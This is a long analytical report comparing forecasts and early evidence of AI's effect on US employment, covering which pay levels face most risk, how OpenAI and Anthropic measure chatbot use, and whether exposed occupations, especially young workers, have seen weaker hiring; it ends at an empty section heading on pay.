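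Demand can change for reasons unrelated to AI, so comparing employment before and after AI adoption isn't enough to isolate AI's effect. An ageing population buys more wills, and higher interest rates may reduce spending on software. Researchers could compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times, or school districts that did and didn't give teachers AI grading tools. If one state relaxed its certification rules for court transcripts and its neighbour did not, the difference in employment would help show how many jobs the rules protect.

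Some of the necessary data may already exist. OpenAI suggests that researchers match its October 2026 release on ChatGPT use to other economic indicators. The release covers work activities but not prices or sales, so researchers could use it to choose which work to study but not to measure how demand responds to prices. Upwork should be able to calculate the number of contracts, rates and hours billed in each category. If it published those figures for every quarter since 2021, for all projects and not only AI-related ones, outsiders could check whether clients buy more hours of freelance work in the categories where AI has made it cheaper.

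## Whether well-paid or low-paid workers face more risk

Digital Planet projects the highest loss rates in well-paid knowledge work and describes 38 percent of American workers, who hold the country's lowest-paid jobs, as "AI-proof". By contrast, in McKinsey's September report, Ramírez and colleagues expect more than 70 percent of declining employment to be in the bottom two wage quintiles, which normally hold 40 percent of workers. Most of it would be in office support, retail and sales, and transport.

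The other organisations are split too. BLS expects its largest decline in office and administrative support, with 752,100 fewer jobs by 2035, which fits McKinsey's answer better. Anthropic's results fit Digital Planet's answer, since the quarter of workers most exposed to Claude earned 47 percent more than those with no exposure.

| Estimate | Work most affected | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Planet: share of jobs lost | Writing, programming, web design | Lost jobs pay about a fifth more than the average job |
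| Anthropic: tasks done with Claude | Programming, customer service, data entry | 47% more than workers with zero exposure |
| Anthropic: tasks robots can do | Driving, warehouse work | Lower than for other workers |
| McKinsey: declining employment | Office support, retail and sales, transport | More than 70% in the bottom two quintiles |
| OpenAI: high automation risk | Data entry, telemarketing, proofreading | Not published |

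Much of the conflict comes from whether an estimate includes robots and older machines, whether it looks two to five years ahead or ten, and whether it gives the share or the number of an occupation's jobs lost. McKinsey also sets job growth against the losses, which may matter just as much.

### Low-paid workers in well-paid groups

The 47 percent pay gap is between the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30 percent who score zero. It leaves out nearly half the workforce, so it doesn't show how exposed workers' pay compares with the average. The two groups also differ greatly in education. Among the most exposed, 17.4 percent have a graduate degree, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed.

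The average wage of exposed workers can also be high even if some of them are poorly paid, because the group includes data entry keyers and customer service representatives as well as programmers. For example, if unexposed workers earn $20 an hour and exposed workers average $29.40, half of the exposed workers could earn $40 and the other half $18.80, which is less than the unexposed workers earn.

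Digital Planet's figures are similarly mixed within industries. In finance and insurance, it projects a loss of 16.5 percent of jobs but only 14.6 percent of pay, so the lost jobs pay about 11 percent less than the industry's average. Digital Planet attributes this to repetitive clerical and data-processing roles. In manufacturing, the lost jobs pay about 40 percent more than average, because office staff are more vulnerable than factory workers.

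A lower-paid job in finance isn't necessarily low-paid by national standards. Digital Planet's projected income loss for the industry comes to roughly $89,000 per lost job. Across all industries, the projected losses make up about 6 percent of jobs and 7.5 percent of pay, so the average lost job pays about a fifth more than the average job. The projected losses lean towards better-paid workers, but less than the examples of writers and programmers suggest.

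How people use AI may matter more than how much they use it. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, found a small positive correlation between exposure and income. But uses that help workers were associated with higher wages, and uses that automate tasks with lower wages. This may partly explain why professionals score high on exposure while clerical jobs are projected to decline.

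The correlation doesn't show that AI changed anyone's pay. Equitable Growth, the think tank that published the paper, describes the pattern as AI's effect on incomes, but low-paid jobs may contain more routine tasks that people can delegate entirely to AI.

### Loss rates and numbers of jobs

If an occupation with 100,000 workers loses 55 percent of its jobs, 55,000 jobs disappear. If an occupation with 2.8 million workers, about the size of customer service, loses 5 percent, 140,000 disappear. Which occupation ranks first depends on whether the ranking uses the loss rate or the number of jobs lost.

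Digital Planet's projections for whole industries show the same reversal:

| Industry | Share of jobs lost | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 18.3% | 522,000 |
| Retail trade | 3.8% | 596,000 |
| Health care and social assistance | 3.6% | 819,000 |
| Transportation and warehousing | 2.3% | 165,000 |
| Accommodation and food services | 0.6% | 84,000 |

The information industry has the highest rate of job loss, but retail and health care each lose more jobs in total. A government planning a retraining budget needs the total, while the rate is more useful to someone choosing a career.

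The rate of decline also affects how jobs disappear. A 5 percent fall over ten years is about 0.5 percent a year, which employers could manage by not replacing some of the people who leave. A 55 percent fall over five years is about 15 percent a year, so employers would be much more likely to lay people off. The smaller occupation could therefore have more layoffs even though it loses fewer jobs.

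McKinsey's estimates imply that low-paid jobs would decline at a higher rate, not only in larger numbers, if each pay quintile holds a fifth of all jobs. The bottom two quintiles would then hold 40 percent of jobs but account for more than 70 percent of the decline, so their rate of decline would be at least 3.5 times that of the rest of the workforce.

### Ten years of growth

This is partly because McKinsey counts jobs added by new demand, while Digital Planet counts only losses. Suppose automation removes 30 of every 100 analyst jobs over ten years and new demand adds 35, while automation removes 20 of every 100 clerk jobs and new demand adds 5. Analysts do worse by Digital Planet's method, but by McKinsey's they gain a net five jobs per 100 while clerks lose a net 15.

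Ramírez and colleagues expect roughly 60 percent of growing employment to be in the top two pay quintiles. Growth could therefore offset many job losses in well-paid occupations, whereas Digital Planet would count those losses in full.

A longer horizon makes this more likely. A company can cut its analysts within two years, while its customers may take much longer to find new uses for cheap analysis. Both estimates could then be right about the same occupation, which would lose jobs first and add them later. The growth would come too late for analysts who lose their jobs early and can't wait.

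### Robots and low-paid work

Measures based on language models give low scores to most manual work, much of which is poorly paid. Anthropic's study of robots, defined as autonomous physical machines that sense and act, covers that work. It finds that exposed workers are more likely to be male, less educated and lower-paid, whereas the most exposed workers in Anthropic's study of Claude were more likely to be female, more educated and higher-paid.

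Robots and language models together can do or speed up about 80 percent of job tasks, measured by working time. The rest are highly interpersonal or need physical skills that robots don't yet have. Because so much work is exposed to one technology or the other, exposure alone is weak evidence of whether well-paid or low-paid workers face more risk.

Cost separates them better, since robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. The researchers assume that robot prices keep falling by about 3 percent a year, according to a Korean news report on the study (최, 2026, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*). At that pace, a 20 percent fall would take about seven years and raise the cost-competitive share only to 0.8 percent of working time. Anthropic estimates that the share would take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

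If that forecast is right, robots will replace few low-paid workers within the two to five years that Digital Planet considers, or even within McKinsey's ten. Packing is an exception, because robots can do 97 percent of the tasks and are already competitive on cost. Welding is more typical. A robot with cameras and AI can weld, but 최 reports that automating the surrounding work, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as a human worker.

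Low wages also give some protection. A robot that costs $20 an hour undercuts a worker paid $25 an hour but not one paid $15. Software often costs so little per task that low pay protects an office worker much less.

The 40-year estimate is fragile because it assumes that past price trends will continue. If manufacturers learned to mass-produce general-purpose robots, prices could fall much faster. Anthropic finds that each year robots become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they couldn't do before. At that pace, the share of physical work they can do would rise from 74 percent to about 79 percent in ten years, so price would remain the main obstacle.

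Historically, low-paid manual workers have had more reason to worry. Over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell further in jobs more exposed to robots than in other jobs. But robots may not be the cause, since competition from imports affected many of the same factories. Anthropic pointed out in its March paper that studies of industrial robots reach opposing conclusions about their effect on employment.

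### Cashiers and truck drivers

Cashiers are a good test of whether exposure measures should count older automation. Self-checkout doesn't need a language model or a robot arm, because customers scan and bag their own shopping. Researchers who ask whether AI can do each of a cashier's tasks could therefore score scanning at zero even as shops need fewer cashiers. Chatbot records wouldn't show the change either.

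McKinsey defines automation as any use of technology to do work that would otherwise take human effort, which is broad enough to include self-checkout. Digital Planet projects that retail will lose 3.8 percent of its jobs, and the lost jobs pay about 7 percent more than the industry average. That suggests the losses would fall more on office and specialist staff than on cashiers.

McKinsey's approach is the better guide to whether there will be fewer cashiers in ten years, because shops already have the technology. Digital Planet's low figure for retail is still defensible as an estimate of what recent AI will do. McKinsey's broader estimate is more useful to a cashier who wants to know whether the job will last, because being laid off has much the same effect whatever the cause.

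How exposed truck drivers appear depends mainly on whether a study counts self-driving vehicles. Anthropic treats driving as highly exposed to robots, while Digital Planet classifies operating vehicles as physical work and lowers its projected losses for that reason.

The reduction is reasonable over two to five years because companies would have to buy self-driving vehicles and get permission to use them on each route. It is harder to defend over ten years because the technology can already handle some roads, and freight companies could start with long motorway trips between depots.

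Even then, someone may have to secure the load, inspect the truck and deal with problems at the delivery site. If a company can use local drivers for those tasks and automate the motorway section, it will need fewer long-haul drivers, but the savings will be small if every truck still needs a person on board. McKinsey's expectation of large job losses in transport is plausible for drivers, but it depends on such details much more than its projection for office work does.

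Even if McKinsey left out robots, its answer would not match Digital Planet's, because many office support workers are low-paid and exposed to the same technology as programmers and writers.

### Where OpenAI's groups fall

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published average pay for its four groups. Outsiders can't calculate it without a full list of the occupations in each group.

OpenAI's published examples suggest an answer closer to McKinsey's. The high-risk examples are mostly routine office jobs, while lawyers, accountants and software developers are in the reorganize group. Licensing laws, which the framework takes into account, tend to protect professionals, who are often well paid.

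Under OpenAI's framework, the number of professional jobs may still fall, but the occupations are more likely to survive in some form. Digital Planet's formula does not lower lawyers' estimated risk to account for licensing rules.

Digital Planet's phrase for safe jobs, "the near-poverty zone", also looks too gloomy given the jobs OpenAI expects to see less immediate change. These include many food-service jobs, but also skilled trades that can pay well, such as electrical work and plumbing. Jobs with low exposure to language models pay less on average, but not all of them pay poverty wages.

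### Which workers could move to other jobs

Losing a job does less harm to someone who can quickly find another at similar pay. McKinsey estimates that only about one worker in seven has a direct path to a growing occupation, and almost half face serious barriers. Ramírez and colleagues expect the rest, more than a third, to need some new skills or have to accept a pay cut.

Under McKinsey's projections, low-paid workers would find it harder to move to new jobs, because most losses are in low-paid occupations and most gains are in high-paid ones. Suppose that shrinking occupations lose 100 jobs and growing ones add 140, in line with McKinsey's shares. At least 70 of the lost jobs are in the bottom two pay quintiles, but only about 56 of the new ones are outside the top two. Even if displaced low-paid workers took all 56, 14 of the 70 workers would still have to move into the top two quintiles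 or find a vacancy in an occupation that isn't growing.

Credentials often keep workers out of growing jobs, roughly 85 percent of which require a credential or certification. Only governments can change the requirements set by law, but employers could drop those that are their own preferences. Dropping a degree requirement where experience is enough could help an administrative worker move into one of these jobs at a lower cost than a retraining programme.

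Well-paid workers have some advantages if they have to change jobs. The most exposed workers in Anthropic's study are almost four times as likely as the unexposed to have a graduate degree, and people with higher pay have usually had more chance to save. But a degree doesn't qualify someone for licensed work in another field. A writer with a master's degree still needs years of training to become a nurse.

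The occupations closest to a worker's own may also be exposed to AI. A computer programmer could probably become a web developer or database architect with relatively little retraining, but Digital Planet gives both occupations higher exposure scores than programming. Moving into management might be safer, although it would make less use of the skills that AI has made cheaper.

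## Whether current AI use shows which jobs are at risk

Anthropic and OpenAI use records of what people do with their chatbots for different purposes. Massenkoff and McCrory treat work that people already hand to Claude as an early warning, which they hope will help identify vulnerable jobs "before displacement is visible". Richmond uses ChatGPT records to check OpenAI's four groups, reasoning that use should be heaviest where the framework predicts the most pressure. Workers can learn little from either approach unless use is clearly higher in jobs that will shrink than in jobs that will grow, and OpenAI's own figures show almost no such difference.

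### How OpenAI counts use

OpenAI's measure, realized exposure, is the share of an occupation's task time that is theoretically exposed and also appears in ChatGPT use. It covers work-related conversations on consumer accounts in the second half of 2025. Richmond links the conversations to tasks and compares each task's share of ChatGPT use with its share of all US working time. A task that takes up 0.2 percent of working time but only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT use counts as half realized. At 0.2 percent of use it counts in full, and any further use adds nothing. Written out, the description amounts to:

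realized exposure = sum over exposed tasks of (share of the occupation's time × use ratio, capped at 1)

The use ratio is the task's share of ChatGPT use divided by its share of US working time. Anthropic has no such ratio. It counts a task once Claude use passes a threshold, gives augmentative use half the weight of automated use, and includes API traffic from other companies' software. The two methods can give very different results for the same invented office job:

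| Task | Share of working time | Use ratio in ChatGPT | OpenAI's method | Type of use in Claude | Anthropic's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter figures from invoices | 50% | 0.25 | 12.5% | Automated | 50% |
| Draft letters to suppliers | 30% | 2.5, capped at 1 | 30% | Augmentative | 15% |
| Receive deliveries | 20% | Not exposed | 0% | None | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 42.5% | | 65% |

With these made-up numbers, letters contribute most to OpenAI's total and invoices contribute most to Anthropic's. The contrast is realistic because people often ask a chatbot for help with a letter, while a company that automates its invoices is more likely to connect its accounting software to a model through an API. OpenAI's figures exclude API traffic, which includes much of the use that is most likely to replace workers.

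The realized exposure calculation compares shares, so the total amount of ChatGPT use doesn't affect the result. A realized exposure of 42.5 percent therefore doesn't mean that people use ChatGPT for 42.5 percent of the work. If every American worker used ChatGPT for one minute a week, and those minutes were spread across tasks in proportion to working time, every exposed task would count in full.

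For the same reason, an occupation's score can fall while people use ChatGPT more for its tasks. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that requests for advice rose from 5.5 to 9.0 percent of US work use in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7 percent. If computer tasks had started at 8 percent and total use had doubled, people would be using ChatGPT for those tasks about two-thirds more, but the tasks' use ratio would have dropped. Richmond plans to index later updates to the 2025 level so they can show growth, but has not explained how that will work.

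### Use in OpenAI's four groups

Richmond reports realized and theoretical exposure for each group, weighted by employment. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those figures.

| Group | Theoretical exposure | Realized exposure | Realized as a share of theoretical | Realized exposure if that share were the same in every group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 90.0% | 23.8% | 26% | 22.7% |
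| Grow with AI | 72.4% | 22.7% | 31% | 18.3% |
| Reorganize | 67.1% | 14.9% | 22% | 16.9% |
| Less immediate change | 27.4% | 6.4% | 23% | 6.9% |

Realized exposure, which measures current AI use, is 3.7 times as high in the high-risk group as in the group with less immediate change. Most of that gap follows from the exposure ratings, because realized exposure includes only theoretically exposed tasks, and theoretical exposure is 3.3 times as high in the high-risk group. Across the whole workforce, realized exposure is about a quarter of theoretical exposure. Multiplying each group's theoretical exposure by that fraction gives a figure within about two percentage points of its actual realized exposure, except in the group that may grow.

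Richmond argues that the differences between groups show that human necessity, demand and institutions, as well as technical feasibility, limit adoption. The report cites the gap between theoretical and realized exposure, which is largest in the high-risk group, at 66.2 percentage points. But a group with more exposed work tends to have a larger gap in points even if people in every group use ChatGPT for the same fraction of what is feasible. That fraction varies only from 22 to 31 percent across the groups.

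These records are hard to use as a warning of job losses because ChatGPT use is also high in the jobs that OpenAI expects to grow. Realized exposure in those jobs is only 1.1 points below that of the high-risk group and about 50% higher than in the reorganize group, where OpenAI thinks employment may fall. Ranking the groups by ChatGPT use would therefore suggest that tutors and financial advisers are at greater risk than lawyers and accountants.

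This doesn't prove that use is a bad predictor, because OpenAI's groups are also predictions. If heavy use does lead to job losses, OpenAI may have been too optimistic about the 12 percent of jobs in the growth group. If OpenAI is right about demand, heavy use in those jobs could lower the price of services enough to attract new customers. The usage records are consistent with both possibilities, so they can't confirm the part of the framework that goes beyond exposure.

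OpenAI's publications also describe the difference in use inconsistently. In the April report, Richmond writes that people use ChatGPT about three times as much in high-risk jobs as in "jobs facing less immediate pressure". OpenAI's web article instead compares high-risk jobs with "the workforce more broadly". The published figures imply a workforce average of about 13.5 percent, which would make use in high-risk jobs only 1.8 times the average. The report's comparison is much closer to the data, although the ratio there is 3.7 rather than three. OpenAI may have based the threefold figure on another measure of use, such as one without the cap.

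### ChatGPT and Claude records compared

The pattern of AI use appears to depend heavily on which company's records researchers analyze, which makes chatbot records less reliable as a warning about jobs. Bick and colleagues compared how use is spread across tasks in data from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot and in their own survey of US workers. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. Even at 0.4, one source would account for only 16 percent of the variation in another.

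Noise in the survey is unlikely to explain such weak agreement. Bick and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 people in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, and the share of workers using AI for each task correlated at roughly 0.75 between rounds. OpenAI's and Anthropic's occupation scores may agree more closely than the raw records do, but this would be partly because both companies average over many tasks and rely on the same 2023 ratings.

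The companies have different customers, but Bick and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to software that labels too many conversations as generic activities. The software labelled more than 15 percent of the ChatGPT conversations they examined as editing written materials or documents, though only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. The ten most common tasks make up 46 to 61 percent of use in the chatbot data, compared with 22 percent in the survey.

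This kind of mislabelling probably makes OpenAI's realized exposure too low. Suppose a lawyer asks ChatGPT to tighten a clause in a contract and the software records the request as editing. Editing is already far above its cap, so the request adds nothing to realized exposure, though it might have if it had been recorded as drafting legal documents. Even if the 2.4 percent of workers did nothing but edit, the cap would exclude at least 12.6 of the 15 percentage points.

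The cap seems to discard most ChatGPT use. If Richmond's calculation works as described, the workforce average of 13.5 percent is also the share of work-related use that counts towards the scores. The other 86 percent or so either exceeds a cap or falls on tasks that the 2023 ratings treat as unexposed. Part of the "capability overhang", OpenAI's term for the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for, may therefore arise because conversations are concentrated in a few categories.

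Bick and colleagues also include Massenkoff and McCrory's work among studies whose occupation measures are likely to be inaccurate for this reason. Anthropic's threshold limits the effect of overcounted tasks, but a specialised task can still fall below the threshold if the software wrongly labels conversations about it as editing.

### Tasks from other people's jobs

Both companies calculate these scores without knowing their users' occupations. Richmond states that OpenAI did not observe or infer any user's occupation, and Anthropic's scores likewise depend on the content of conversations. Requests from people outside an occupation can therefore count towards its score.

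OpenAI did know people's jobs in its July study of tasks from other occupations. It used the roles they gave when they signed up for ChatGPT Business, and looked at work-related messages from the same people's individual accounts. The study covered eight groups of US users, including lawyers, engineers, marketers and customer service staff.

| What the message was about | Share of work-related messages |
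|---|---|
| Tasks common to many occupations, such as writing emails | 61.5% |
| Tasks of the user's own occupation | 21.8% |
| Tasks of another occupation | 16.8% |

Only about one message in five was clear evidence of AI use in the user's own specialised work. The 16.8 percent figure may be too low, because OpenAI dropped specialised messages that matched none of the eight groups, such as those about health care. The sample also doesn't represent the whole workforce, so the share could be different among nurses or shop managers.

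The effect on exposure scores would vary by occupation. Engineering tasks make up 7.4 percent of messages from people in the other seven groups, and marketing tasks 8.9 percent, but design tasks only 1.7 percent. A score based on the content of messages will therefore attribute much of the use by people in other occupations to engineers and marketers, and little to designers. Designers ask about other occupations' work in 35.2 percent of their messages, which would raise the scores of marketers and engineers instead of their own.

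The scores can still be useful, because outsiders' use can be a better sign of risk than specialists' use. A lawyer who drafts leases with ChatGPT is still doing the work, but a landlord who drafts one without a lawyer may be doing work that a lawyer would otherwise have been paid for. The July study can't show how often that happens, because OpenAI did not observe whether people used the output, whether a specialist reviewed it, or whether they could have done the task without AI.

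The share of workers' AI use that goes to tasks outside their own occupation may be growing quickly. 东方财富网's *OpenAI研究：AI正推动员工承担更多跨职业任务* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's September follow-up of about 6,200 workers, this share rose from 13.1 percent in April 2026 to 25.9 percent in July. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) adds that some of these tasks become a regular part of how people use AI. Part of the rise may come from practice, since Bick and colleagues find that experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks. If the trend continues, records that lack the user's occupation will become a less reliable measure of how much specialists themselves use AI.

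### When workers in exposed jobs rarely use AI

A survey avoids this problem by asking workers about their own jobs. Bick and colleagues find the highest use in computing, business and professional occupations, but this ranking doesn't separate growing jobs from shrinking ones either. At work, 79.7 percent of personal financial advisers and 78.8 percent of software developers use generative AI, although OpenAI expects the advisers to benefit from AI and the developers' jobs to be reorganized.

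Clerical workers use AI much less than their exposure scores suggest. Only 7.6 percent of receptionists and information clerks use it for work, a smaller share than among cleaners or fast-food workers. Bick and colleagues suggest that some clerical workers may have modest technology skills or face privacy and compliance rules that keep them from using AI.

These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that use is highest in the high-risk group, which includes data-entry and some administrative jobs. One possible explanation is that much of the clerical work in ChatGPT's records comes from managers and professionals. A manager who used to ask an administrative assistant to write up minutes can now give rough notes to ChatGPT. The assistant would then have less work because of AI but report no AI use in a survey.

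Low AI use among workers is therefore not good evidence that their jobs are safe. The survey also counts only AI use that workers know about, so it could miss software that an employer has installed to sort forms or answer routine enquiries.

Use on consumer accounts could even fall as jobs disappear. Suppose a company's customer service agents draft replies with ChatGPT on their own accounts, and the company then installs a system that answers most customers directly. As agents leave, their conversations disappear from the consumer records, so OpenAI's method could show a decline in use. Anthropic's method includes API traffic, so it would capture the new system's activity if the system ran on Claude.

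Anthropic's method is therefore better suited to giving a warning, but it can't show whether automation will reduce employment. API traffic could look the same whether a company lays off its human agents or gives them other work. To tell which happened, researchers would need to link records of automated use to the same employers' staffing and sales.

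## Whether flagged occupations have done worse so far

If exposure measures identify jobs at risk, the occupations they flag should eventually have higher unemployment, less hiring or weaker pay than others. As of late 2026, most tests have found no extra unemployment in those occupations, but employers have been hiring fewer young people into them. The evidence on pay is mixed.

### Tests against unemployment

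Richmond tested OpenAI's four groups with the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. Richmond assigned employed people to a group by their current occupation and unemployed people by their most recent one.

| OpenAI's group | Unemployment, early 2024 | Unemployment, early 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 3.3% | 3.6% | +0.3 |
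| Reorganize | 2.9% | 3.2% | +0.3 |
| Grow with AI | 3.5% | 3.8% | +0.3 |
| Less immediate change | 4.5% | 5.1% | +0.6 |

Unemployment rose most in the group that OpenAI expects to change least. It rose by the same amount in all three exposed groups, so the figures don't yet support OpenAI's distinction between jobs at high risk and jobs that may grow. Richmond acknowledges that exposure is not yet strongly related to changes in employment.

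This simple before-and-after comparison starts more than a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it misses any earlier effect. It also can't separate AI from other causes. A slowdown in construction, for example, could have raised unemployment among roofers by more than AI raised it among clerks.

Massenkoff and McCrory used the same survey to test Anthropic's scores more carefully. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent whose occupations score zero, and checked whether the gap between the two groups' unemployment rates changed after ChatGPT's release. Anything that affected both groups' rates equally would not change this gap. Unemployment rose slightly more among the exposed workers, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

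They estimate that the test could detect a difference of about one percentage point. Unemployment among the most exposed workers is about 3 percent, so a doubling, like the national one in the 2007–2009 recession, would be easy to detect. By McKinsey's count of 157 million US workers, one percentage point of the most exposed quarter is almost 400,000 people, so AI could have put 200,000 workers in that quarter out of work without the test detecting it.

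The test makes mass displacement before 2026 unlikely. Even Digital Planet's slow scenario, with 2.7 million jobs lost, would raise unemployment in the most exposed quarter by about seven points if all the losses fell there and nobody found other work. But that projection covers the two to five years after March 2026, the month Anthropic published its result, so the result doesn't contradict it.

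The Budget Lab at Yale looks for disruption across the whole economy by tracking how quickly the mix of occupations is changing and how long people from highly exposed jobs stay unemployed. Early in 2026 it described a labour market of "stability, not major disruption" (Fortune, 2026). Its update of 14 October found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

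### Why unemployment can miss the effect

An occupation can shrink without anyone losing a job. If 1,000 people work in an occupation and 12 percent leave each year to retire or do something else, employers have to hire 120 people a year to keep the number steady. If they hire only 90 a year, the occupation will be about 12 percent smaller after five years. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of rising unemployment.

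People whom employers didn't hire may not appear in the unemployment figures for the occupation they hoped to enter. A graduate looking for a first job has no previous occupation, so neither Richmond nor Massenkoff and McCrory can assign her to an exposed group. If she takes a job in a café, she counts as employed in food service. If she goes back to university or stops looking for work, she doesn't count as unemployed.

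Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked for some of these missing people using CPS data for June to August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. Graduate unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed made the graduate rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

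These results make it less likely that large numbers of graduates have given up looking for work because of AI. They don't rule out a shift towards jobs that graduates would once have turned down, because a graduate working in a café still counts as employed.

The business cycle can hide an effect of AI or look like one. Early in the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among the least exposed workers, many of whom had to work in person. A researcher who looked only at those months could have concluded that AI exposure protects jobs. A general hiring slowdown mostly hurts people who don't yet have a job, and many exposed occupations recruit new graduates. Hiring of young people could therefore fall most in exposed occupations even if AI had no effect.

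### Hiring of young workers

Massenkoff and McCrory also measured the share of 22-to-25-year-olds in the survey who started a new job each month. That share stayed at about 2 percent in unexposed occupations but fell by about half a percentage point in the most exposed ones. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, job starts in exposed occupations were 14 percent lower than in 2022, relative to unexposed ones. They found no such fall among workers over 25.

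The 14 percent figure is only just statistically significant, and Massenkoff and McCrory looked at several outcomes, which increases the chance that one would appear significant by luck. Some of the young people may also have stayed in their existing jobs, found work elsewhere or returned to education. TechInformed reports that the first version of the chart reversed the labels of the two groups and that Anthropic corrected it on 8 March, three days after publication.

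Payroll records give much stronger evidence of the same pattern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper divides occupations into five groups by exposure, using the 2023 ratings that GPT-4 produced for Eloundou and colleagues.

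Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Relative to their starting levels, the exposed groups ended 19 percent behind the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

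Since 2022, the share of young workers who leave their employers each year has fallen at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones. The gap comes from hiring, which fits the unemployment results.

The Budget Lab can find stability in the same economy because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of the jobs in the ADP sample, and 57 percent of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. An 11 percent fall in those exposed jobs removes only about 0.6 percent of all jobs, which is easy to miss in national totals. Employment grew by 6 percent across the whole sample and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

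Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and they examine several other explanations. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or computer occupations, so it isn't just an after-effect of the technology sector's hiring boom. Adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates makes almost no difference.

Education matters much more. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which is no longer statistically significant. The adjusted figures are the better guide if the cause is something that hurt graduates in general, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. But if AI is good at what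 universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed early in the pandemic, but by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, they were back at roughly their 2018–2019 position. They have since fallen about 17 points below it, which the end of a temporary pandemic boom doesn't explain.

The most serious doubt is whether the pattern holds outside ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared ADP's records for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The table shows how much faster or slower young people's employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

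| Industries | ADP payrolls | Government survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The survey's overall gap is small enough to be due to chance, but the two sources nearly match in professional, information and financial services. Changes in how the government weighted its 2024 survey may explain some of the disagreement in other industries. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that young people in exposed office jobs have done worse in those three industries, but much weaker that the same is true across the economy.

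SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, refers to similar declines in the hiring of exposed young workers in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) combined the CPS with government data on job openings. They found that the rates of finding and switching jobs fell more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for others. Those workers also changed what they do within their jobs more often, as OpenAI would expect in occupations that reorganize.

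Some layoffs may also be occurring. California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) matches benefit claims to the AI exposure of claimants' occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe its results as suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with college degrees. Benefit claims are good for detecting layoffs, but they don't capture reduced hiring.

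### What employers report

*Working with AI* (Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a November report that shares its title with Microsoft's Copilot study, draws on 66 interviews with managers at 58 US companies that use Claude. The managers described few layoffs but said their companies had reduced hiring.

*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies it covers were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent after it installed an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules.

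Layoff figures and benefit claims do not include cancelled plans to hire, and cuts to contractors can be just as hard to detect. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) reports that nine companies reduced outsourcing in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work. Many of the affected contractors were abroad, so US employment data would not include their lost work. Cuts to contractors in the US would be consistent with the fall in demand for some kinds of freelance work.

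The interviews also support part of OpenAI's argument. According to Huxiu, among uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55 percent increased output and 19 percent cut costs. But higher output led only a few companies to hire more. Digital Planet's prediction that firms would produce more with the same staff describes most of these companies better.

The sample can't show how common this is. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose companies for variety, not to represent the economy, and that all of them are Anthropic's customers. Managers also have to guess how many people they would have hired without AI, and a company short of money may prefer to attribute a hiring freeze to new technology.

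Anthropic's own hiring has moved in the same direction. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical recruitment, and that hiring managers put more emphasis on judgement and autonomy. The number of junior hires may not have fallen if the company is recruiting more people overall. An AI developer is also likely to reorganize around AI sooner than an insurer or a hospital.

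### Pay and total employment

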